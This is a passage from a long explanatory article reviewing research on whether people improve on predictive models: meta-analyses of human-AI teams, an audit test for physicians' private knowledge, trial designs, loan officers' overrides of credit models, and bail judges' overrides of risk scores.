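| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where software was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but they did not do better than both people alone and AI alone (complementarity). In choices between set options, which include risk decisions, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The average gain in content-creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

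Who was better alone made the largest difference. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and software with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people using the software scored 14 points higher than people alone but four points lower than the software alone. With the birds, the pair scored higher than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody randomly assigned strong or weak participants to the experiments. The result may also depend on how often the person is right when the two disagree. Someone who is usually wrong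 in disagreements must be very selective about overruling the model to improve on its results. In the lender's table, the analyst was right in only 60 of the 170 files on which the analyst and the model disagreed.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. Explaining the output or showing how confident the software was made no significant difference to the results. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to software in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but this is based on only four comparisons, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

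Almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular bank. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or paid online workers. Researchers chose tasks that suit an experiment, and these may not resemble lending work. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since tests suggested that studies finding such gains were more likely to be published. Those tests found no such bias in the loss against the better of the two.

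The comparison is also slightly harsh because it uses whichever of the person or the software scored higher in the experiment. When the two are about equally good, the higher score tends to be a lucky one. That could explain a small loss, but hardly the loss of 0.54 where the software was better.

### Rare errors and newer systems

A reviewer of an early version of the paper, which covered only 25 studies, objected that average performance doesn't capture an important reason for keeping people involved. Institutions do so in bail or radiology, the reviewer argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, because they fear rare, serious errors. In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, and recommend measures that weight errors by their consequences.

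The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that people do catch those errors, and most experiments are too small to check. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, some studies measured accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 cases, and a 1.5% chance in 15. A bank that justifies human review this way should plant some serious errors among its files and count how many the reviewers find.

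The experiments also predate much of today's software. A much larger follow-up doesn't support the idea that the loss was fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction. For the follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

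Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, could measure that loss, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results by both standards. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as ideas for new experiments.

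AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. A separate AI agent agreed with 90% of the decisions it rechecked on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in 30 papers. These checks were small, and the same three people led both analyses. The second analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis is still the closer match for a conventional credit score.

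### Do the experts know something the model doesn't?

A person can be less accurate than a model and still have useful private information. Comparing their error rates won't reveal it, because the person may use that information clumsily or make unrelated mistakes. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for the information directly:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical, or nearly identical, recorded features.
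2. Count the experts' errors in these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times, say 1,000.

If the experts used only the recorded features, swapping their decisions within a pair should not change the number of errors on average. If their real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, they must have known something that the features don't contain.

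Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whether to admit them. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, and guidelines say that patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within that time.

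| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the physicians. With a cut-off of 1, it admitted almost as many of the patients who needed admission as they did, and sent more of the others home. (A cut-off of 7 was right most often, but missed more than a quarter of the bad outcomes.) A hospital looking only at this table might automate the decision.

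The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions changed nothing, because they had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in two. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the split should have been roughly even. They may have used other information, for example by asking whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

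No model, however sophisticated, can recover that knowledge from those nine facts alone, but a model with a tenth fact might. A lender in this position should first ask its analysts what they noticed and try recording it as a feature.

Passing the test is necessary for complementarity with a model that uses the same features, but does not guarantee it. The hospital would still need a way to combine the physicians' knowledge with the score without including their mistakes. The test is also hard to run when a model has hundreds of features, because close pairs are scarce. And it doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as when a patient recovers because a physician admitted her. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to such decisions in college advising by checking whether advisers' actions are still related to students' later results after controlling for the administrative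 data.

A lender can't run the test on approvals and refusals, again because of selective labels. It could instead have analysts mark each approved file as sound or doubtful, and later check whether those marks separate good loans from bad ones among borrowers who look the same on paper.

### What a trial should randomise

Even if analysts have extra information, the lender needs a trial to learn whether they decide better with the model than without it. In the simplest design, software records the model's recommendation for every file but shows it to the analyst for only a random half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) shows how such a trial can compare the person alone, the person with the model and the model alone. It applies the method to a bail trial and finds that the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that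 replacing the judge with the risk score would have made them worse.

Profit per application is a convenient measure for a lender making such a comparison. A refused application earns nothing, so every application has a result and the missing outcomes no longer matter. At the costs given earlier, a model that approves the 7,000 lowest-scoring applicants earns €196 per application. To compare this with the analysts' results, the lender could let the model decide alone in a random third of cases and give the rest to analysts, some with the score and some without. The lender would need a separate measure of harm to applicants.

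Randomising which files show the score assumes that seeing it in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that. In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. People like to be consistent, so the judge might ignore the score, or learn its patterns and apply them to the cases where it is hidden. Either would make decisions in the two groups more alike and shrink the measured effect.

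Raji and Liu model three ways earlier cases could change a judge's response to a score. A judge may follow it more after seeing it more often, less after too many "high risk" warnings, or less after seeing it make mistakes. If a judge starts to follow the score only after seeing it in more than 60% of past cases, a trial that shows it in half of cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow it every time if the court adopted it fully. The result also depends on the threshold used in the trial, because a lower threshold produces more warnings. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no carry-over between cases, but it may have been too weak to detect any.

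The alternative is to randomise people, so that some analysts always see the score and others never do, with files allocated to them at random. The price is precision. Twenty analysts with 500 files each produce 10,000 decisions, but one analyst's decisions resemble each other. If differences between analysts account for just 2% of the variation in results, the trial is about as informative as one with

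10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.02) ≈ 911

independent decisions. More files per analyst would help little. The lender needs more analysts.

### When people get used to a model

Even a trial that randomises people can mislead if it ends too soon. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects, which require four groups. These invented results are from the sixth month of a trial:

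| Analysts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the model | 80% |
| Got it this month | 86% |
| Have had it since the start | 83% |
| Had it until last month, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect of getting the model is a gain of six points. Getting used to it takes away three (the habituation effect), leaving an overall gain of three, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect. Analysts who lose the model do three points worse than those who never had it (a negative skilling effect). In a one-month trial, the lender would have measured twice the gain it eventually got and would not have detected the loss of skill.

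These figures can't show why the benefit shrank. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the analysts, who may have begun to accept every recommendation or to ignore them all. The opposite pattern, an early loss followed by a gain, would suggest that analysts need to practise before they use the model on real applicants.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some analysts always have the model, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates and some lose it at staggered dates. A six-month trial needs at least 12 analysts, one for each schedule, and many more for a precise answer. This design leaves fewer analysts for comparing always having the model with never having it, so a lender with a small team may do better to make only that comparison.

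Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with use. Their own trial design requires the model to stay the same throughout. A lender that retrains its model every month would have to freeze one version for the trial, or it couldn't tell whether a change in results came from the analysts or the model.

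## What loan officers add to credit models

A common reason for giving a loan officer the final say over a model is that she may have private information, which in lending means facts about repayment that are missing from the file. She may learn these from a phone call, a visit to the applicant's workshop or an explanation for a missed payment. Economists often call such facts soft information, in contrast to hard information such as income, which fits into a database field.

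The argument for discretion, meaning the officer's freedom to depart from the model, needs four things to be true:

1. Officers find relevant facts that aren't in the file.
2. Those facts help predict repayment.
3. Officers give them roughly the right weight.
4. Targets, bonuses and friendships don't distort the decision.

Suppose the hypothetical lender has 100 applicants with a 12% risk of default, above its threshold of 9.1%. An officer phones them all, at a cost of €50 a call. Sixty have a good explanation for the blemish on their file, and their true risk is 6%. The other 40 have a true risk of 21%. At the costs given earlier, the result depends on what she does with the answers:

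| What the officer does | Loans approved | Expected profit before the €5,000 for calls |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model and makes no calls | 0 | €0 |
| Sorts the explanations perfectly | 60 | €10,200 |
| Rejects 15 good explanations and believes 10 bad ones | 55 | €1,100 |
| Approves everyone to reach a target | 100 | −€16,000 |

The calls turn up the same useful facts in each of the last three rows, but they cover their cost only if she sorts the explanations well.

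### What officers learn from applicants

Loan officers' notes show what kinds of facts they pick up. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans approved in 2024 by a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and on what amount, interest rate and term. One of 24 officers then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

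About 13% of the approved loans had notes about support from the borrower's family, such as a son willing to help with repayments. Another 15% had an explanation for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. In one case, the borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation, which was now finished. But officers write these notes to justify their own decisions, so the notes alone can't show that the facts were true or that they mattered.

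In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) found that loan officers treat conspicuous hard facts in the file as red flags that show where they need more soft information. For example, a model can record that an applicant is being sued, but an officer can also ask whether the dispute is over an unpaid invoice that the applicant expects to collect next month.

### Giving suppliers a slider

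A randomised experiment with business suppliers provides better evidence that such knowledge predicts repayment. A supplier that delivers goods today and accepts payment next month is making a loan, usually without interest. Credit2B, an American company, scores suppliers' customers with a neural network and recommends a credit line for each. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B to give about half of 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommended line. An email invited them to use it if they had "proprietary information" about a customer. The other suppliers continued to see a fixed number.

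Some suppliers could already depart from the recommendation within limits or with a manager's approval, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. After the slider appeared at the end of November 2018, the gap between actual lending and the recommended lines grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other. Total lending did not change detectably. Suppliers shifted credit from some customers to others, and their increases were larger than their cuts.

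By February, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in payments that slipped from current to between one and 30 days late. Most of the gain came from private companies with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, where the difference was 18%. The difference was about 5% for private companies with an account, which could be due to chance, and close to zero for listed companies. Costello and colleagues infer that models can now use many kinds of public information, so people have an advantage mainly with very obscure borrowers.

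Suppliers' notes fit that explanation. Where lending differed most from the recommendation, 18% of customers had at least one personal comment on file, compared with 6% where it differed least. One comment reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer."

The trial measured only two months of results after the first month with the slider, and a customer who pays a week late may still pay in full. Credit2B did not record the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the loans. They hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research on banks, which had mixed results. Degryse, Liberti and colleagues (2013) found that discretion helped predict defaults beyond public information, whereas Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011) found that loans approved through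 discretion performed no differently from others.

### When the model replaces the officer

An officer with useful private information can still perform worse than a model, because she also has to weigh everything else in the file. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Automated underwriting, in which software decides whether to lend and on what terms, produced 10.2% higher profits per loan and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. An earlier version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications and higher interest rates on the automated loans, so part of the lender's gain came from borrowers who paid more.

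People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human underwriters did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. This suggests giving the hard cases to software, but many institutions send them to people and let software handle the easy ones. The better choice also depends on why a case is hard. Software has the advantage when the file contains many facts that interact, but a person has the advantage when the file lacks a crucial fact that they can ask for.

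Liu's research points to the same weakness with complex files. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender, who used fewer of the available facts, combined them in simple ways and gave too much weight to conspicuous ones. For example, an officer might treat a large existing debt as equally worrying in every case, while a model can learn that it matters much less when income is high and stable.

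Jansen and colleagues compared full automation with loan officers who couldn't see the software's recommendation. Their result is therefore good evidence for automating those car loans if the alternative is the old human process, but it doesn't show whether officers who saw the recommendation could have improved on it.

### Knowing when to disagree

Officers who see a recommendation have the narrower task of finding the cases where it is wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, a result known as complementarity, but the gain varied in size across the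 four conditions.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, opens by reporting that officers in the experiment did better when encouraged to evaluate recommendations critically. Lu explains more specifically that the researchers changed what evaluators could see, and he attributes the gains to a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections to an already highly accurate algorithm. Excessive disagreement made decisions worse, so a manager who simply told officers to challenge the model more often could lose money.

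Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. The reasons helped most when they seemed to contradict the algorithm's recommendation. For example, a system might recommend refusal while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as its main reasons. That mismatch gives an evaluator grounds to look again even if she has no private information. According to Lu, having evaluators and the algorithm work together reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

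*The Power of Disagreement* found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang tested machine explanations in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing to the final result when they had only a large volume of information or only the explanations. When they had both, they made better approval decisions and showed less gender bias. An explanation can show evaluators which part of a file to check, but they also need enough information to check it.

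### Small-business loans in Zhejiang

At the company that Chen and colleagues studied, experts made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide with the model's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest loans, and competition was pushing it towards customers whose files contained less information.

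Chen and colleagues compared the terms officers set in 2024 with the terms the model recommended for the same loans. On average, the officers approved larger credit lines at lower interest rates and for longer. The researchers estimate that the officers added profit equal to 0.209% of the amount lent, or 209 yuan on 100,000, before the cost of the officers' time. The study doesn't compare results from the three periods, and a simple comparison would be misleading because the customers, the rules and the officers had all changed.

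The company never made the loans on the model's terms, so the researchers had to estimate what those loans would have earned. Their results depend heavily on that estimate, as one of their examples shows. The model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which earned the company 5,933 yuan.

| Assumption about the model's terms | Amount drawn | Profit on the model's terms | Officer's contribution |
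|---|---|---|---|
| Half the credit line means half the borrowing | 50,000 | 3,491 | +2,442 |
| The borrower needs 100,000 either way | 100,000 | 6,982 | −1,049 |

Chen and colleagues use the assumption in the upper row and argue that people borrow more when their limit is higher. That may be true on average, but this borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under the model's limit too. When the researchers tried an assumption like the one in the lower row, most of their findings about when officers help became weaker.

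The result also depends on the interest rate used. The model recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, but it still listed an amount, a rate and a term for each. The 0.209% estimate uses the previous month's average rate for those loans. Another calculation in the paper uses the model's own, higher rates throughout. In that calculation, officers do 0.495% worse than the model on average. They still do better on 52% of loans, but a few large losses pull the average down.

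Both calculations treat a recommended refusal as a loan on the terms listed beside it, so they can't show whether the company gained by approving people the model would have turned away. They also leave out everyone the officers refused.

### Targets, friends and holidays

The Zhejiang data are more informative about when officers help and when they do harm, because an error that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change the differences between loans. This table shows how much higher or lower the officers' estimated contribution was in different circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent. The figures come from Chen and colleagues, some converted from standard deviations.

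| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
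| Staff member who prepared the application works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the model has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval came just before or after a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Approval came in one of the day's busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

Soft information is associated with better results, but several ordinary pressures do more harm than any one kind of soft information does good. The most common is pressure to approve loans. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room and counts an officer as behind if she has approved fewer loans so far that day than her colleagues typically had by the same time of day in the previous week.

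A shared home province could have helped, since an officer may better understand a borrower from her own region. The negative result suggests that leniency outweighed any advantage. Because the company assigns applications at random, officers can't pick the files of people they know.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on borrowers with other loans to "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to rely on a model even when it is more accurate. But officers usually lent more than the model recommended, and a larger loan to an indebted borrower loses more money if the borrower defaults. This general tendency to lend more could produce the loss without any special distrust of the model.

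Before July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when evaluating officers, so they had reason to focus on the number of approvals. It then adopted a formula that gave equal weight to that number and to the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to shared provinces and remote areas shrank.

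However, being behind peers did more harm after the change, and so did the behaviour that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. Signs of fatigue affected results only in the second half of the year. Officers may have worked harder on each file and trusted their own judgement more, but the study compares two half-years without a control group. At about the same time, the company also separated the loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans.

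In car lending, too, the gap between people and software was widest around underwriting thresholds where the officer's interests could conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues describe this conflict as an incentive to underprice loans to win business. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that people did worst where they had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. Software earns no bonus, but a lender can create the same problem by setting it to maximise the number of loans.

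### Why the studies reach different answers

Loan officers who make more errors than a model when working alone can still reduce the model's errors by reviewing its recommendations. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 applications and officers working without it make 130. An experiment that compares the two will favour the model by 30 errors. Now suppose the officers see the model's recommendations and override 20 of them, each because a phone call revealed something new. If 15 overrides are right and 5 are wrong, the total falls to 90 errors, and an experiment that compares the model with and without officers will favour keeping them.

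*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered trial that could make both comparisons at one bank. The researchers plan to train an AI assistant on the bank's past loans, give it to randomly chosen officers, and compare their performance with that of the assistant alone and that of officers without it.

How much officers can learn also varies between lenders. A supplier sees a customer's orders change and may visit its premises, so it can notice trouble before the customer misses a payment. An officer who only rereads the application has no such advantage and may give extra weight to information the model has already used. The supplier experiment suggests that the supplier's advantage can disappear even among small private companies once enough of their information is public.

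Researchers also define success differently. In the supplier experiment, customers with many competing suppliers paid late more often after suppliers got the slider, although this result was only borderline statistically significant. Suppliers with the slider also received more orders. If they knowingly accepted some late payments to win sales, a test based only on late payment would count a sensible business decision as an error. But the estimate for orders is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero, and the researchers did not measure whether the sales were worth the risk.

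A lender choosing between these arrangements should therefore test the one it plans to use and subtract the cost of the officers' calls from whatever their overrides earn.

### Advice that clients can ignore

Clients can ignore a bank's investment advice, whereas borrowers can't overrule its decision to refuse a loan. A banker's involvement could therefore affect the quality of the advice or how many clients follow it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) examines both effects in a study with a large European savings bank. Some of the advice came from AI alone and some from AI with a banker who had the final say. The researchers gave it to customers and measured how far they followed it.

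*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* reports results that run contrary to the concern that people would override the AI's output inefficiently. That is a weaker claim than saying that bankers improve the advice, but a banker can also be useful by making clients more likely to follow good advice. Suppose following good advice is worth €200 to a client. If 50 of 100 clients follow it when it comes from software and 60 follow it when a banker has approved it, her involvement is worth €2,000 even if she changes nothing. If following the advice instead cost each client €200, the ten extra followers would lose €2,000 in total.

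## Overrides in bail and child protection

Like loan officers, judges and child-protection workers can override a risk score, but their mistakes may jail a harmless person or leave a child in danger. Studies of their overrides seem to conflict. In one American city, most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. In a Wisconsin court, replacing the judge with a risk score would have made decisions worse. In Colorado, a score seems to have reduced children's injuries even though workers didn't investigate more of the children it rated as high-risk.

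### The case for limiting judges' discretion

Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) made an influential case for relying more on algorithms in bail. They trained a model that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and compared the releases it would have recommended with those judges had ordered. At the same release rate, the model did substantially better than judges working alone.

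Courts that adopt an algorithm usually let judges override it, hoping that what judges know and the algorithm doesn't will improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether it does, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

In that city, a judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention if the arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They generally based their decisions on the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

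The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. This gives researchers a clear standard for judging the decisions, but they still face the problem of selective labels.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will match it exactly in this comparison, however lenient or strict she is, so only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse.

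Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants will have gone to jail, so their outcomes are missing. But other judges released similar people. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, which makes it close to chance which judge gets a particular defendant among those who arrive in the same shift. The researchers used this in three steps:

1. They took all defendants with scores at or below a cut-off. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among those she released. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
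2. They repeated this for many cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate they needed. They then compared each judge with the algorithm.
3. They estimated what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, allowing for luck among judges with few cases.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of a low-scoring group and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% commit misconduct. Extending the line through these two points to full release gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if the algorithm released the whole group.

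The first step works best when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, because the line then needs little extending. Many judges in this city did so for defendants with low scores. The method doesn't assume that judges are equally skilled. Some other studies of judges do, but that assumption would make no sense in a study of differences in skill.

### How the judges did

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
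|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct under the judges, at the same release rate | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing the same share at random | 69% | 14.1 |

The 2.4-point increase is about 15% of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person can improve on it. The abstract of the version that a journal later accepted gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

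The comparison with random release is the most striking result and the least certain. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct, which would make the jailed defendants safer than the released ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

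Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges might have been pursuing another aim. They counted only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They also looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels, and at more and less serious charges. In each of these groups, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

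The city's algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and co-authors had built, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the only significant difference in background. The groups did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training.

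To find out how the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The two sets of predicted decisions had nearly the same misconduct rates, so both groups were using those facts similarly. The better judges' actual decisions had less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' actual decisions had more. The groups therefore seem to differ in how they used the other information they had.

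The weaker judges more often jailed people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct. Their rate of imposing money bail was about ten percentage points higher. The better judges made more use of supervision and conditions such as drug or alcohol treatment.

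The two groups of judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of somebody arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and the judge hearing it was usually not the one who had released the person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

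In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay. These findings are only suggestive, partly because the groups overlap in skill. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would count as one of the better judges.

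Judges' skill did persist, however. Among 54 judges with enough cases, those predicted from the first half of the data to do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second half. A court could in principle let only its best judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Training may be more practical. For example, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set money bail.

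### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael, Imai and their co-authors analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. A single judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in half of the cases.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on somebody who would not have been arrested again without it, or if somebody the judge released on a signature bond was arrested again.

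They also estimated how the score would have done alone, but because of selective labels, they could only calculate the best and worst results the missing outcomes allowed. Even in the best case, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They could not detect a difference between the score and the judge in how often people were released and then arrested. Decisions by Llama 3, an openly available language model, were also harsher than the judge's when it was given the same facts.

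If needless cash bail is given at least 1.78 times as much weight as releasing someone who is arrested again, the judge is clearly better than the score. At lower weights the comparison is inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

### How both results can hold

The Dane County trial compared the judge with the score at the score's own cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. An algorithm can lose the first comparison and win the second. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without bail:

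| Who decides | Given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Algorithm, at its own cut-off | 40 | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Algorithm, at the judge's rate | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

This algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its designers set the cut-off too low. Replacing the judge's decisions with its recommendations would add six errors, whereas using its ranking at the judge's bail rate would remove four. The analysis did not test the Dane County score at the judge's rate, so the same may or may not be true of it.

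If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a trial with a single judge could have happened to pick one who does. The mid-Atlantic judges also had little chance to learn anything beyond the written report, since they normally decided before speaking to the defendant. The Dane County figures are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final results could differ.

According to both studies, showing a judge a score does not ensure that the judge uses it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

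### Sentencing and the cost of being wrong

Overrides are harder to call mistakes in sentencing than in bail. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges also frequently override risk scores in sentencing. But as Angelova and colleagues point out, a sentencing judge may legally pursue several aims, and the score may predict only one of them. Suppose a 19-year-old gets a high score because young people reoffend more often. The judge may still give him a shorter sentence because she considers someone of that age less to blame. If he reoffends, a researcher who looks only at reoffending will count her decision as an error, even though she may have understood the risk.

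A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing her view of the risk. Albright, an economist who has studied bail recommendations, argues that they make mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge may face angry headlines, but she can defend her decision more easily if the algorithm recommended release.

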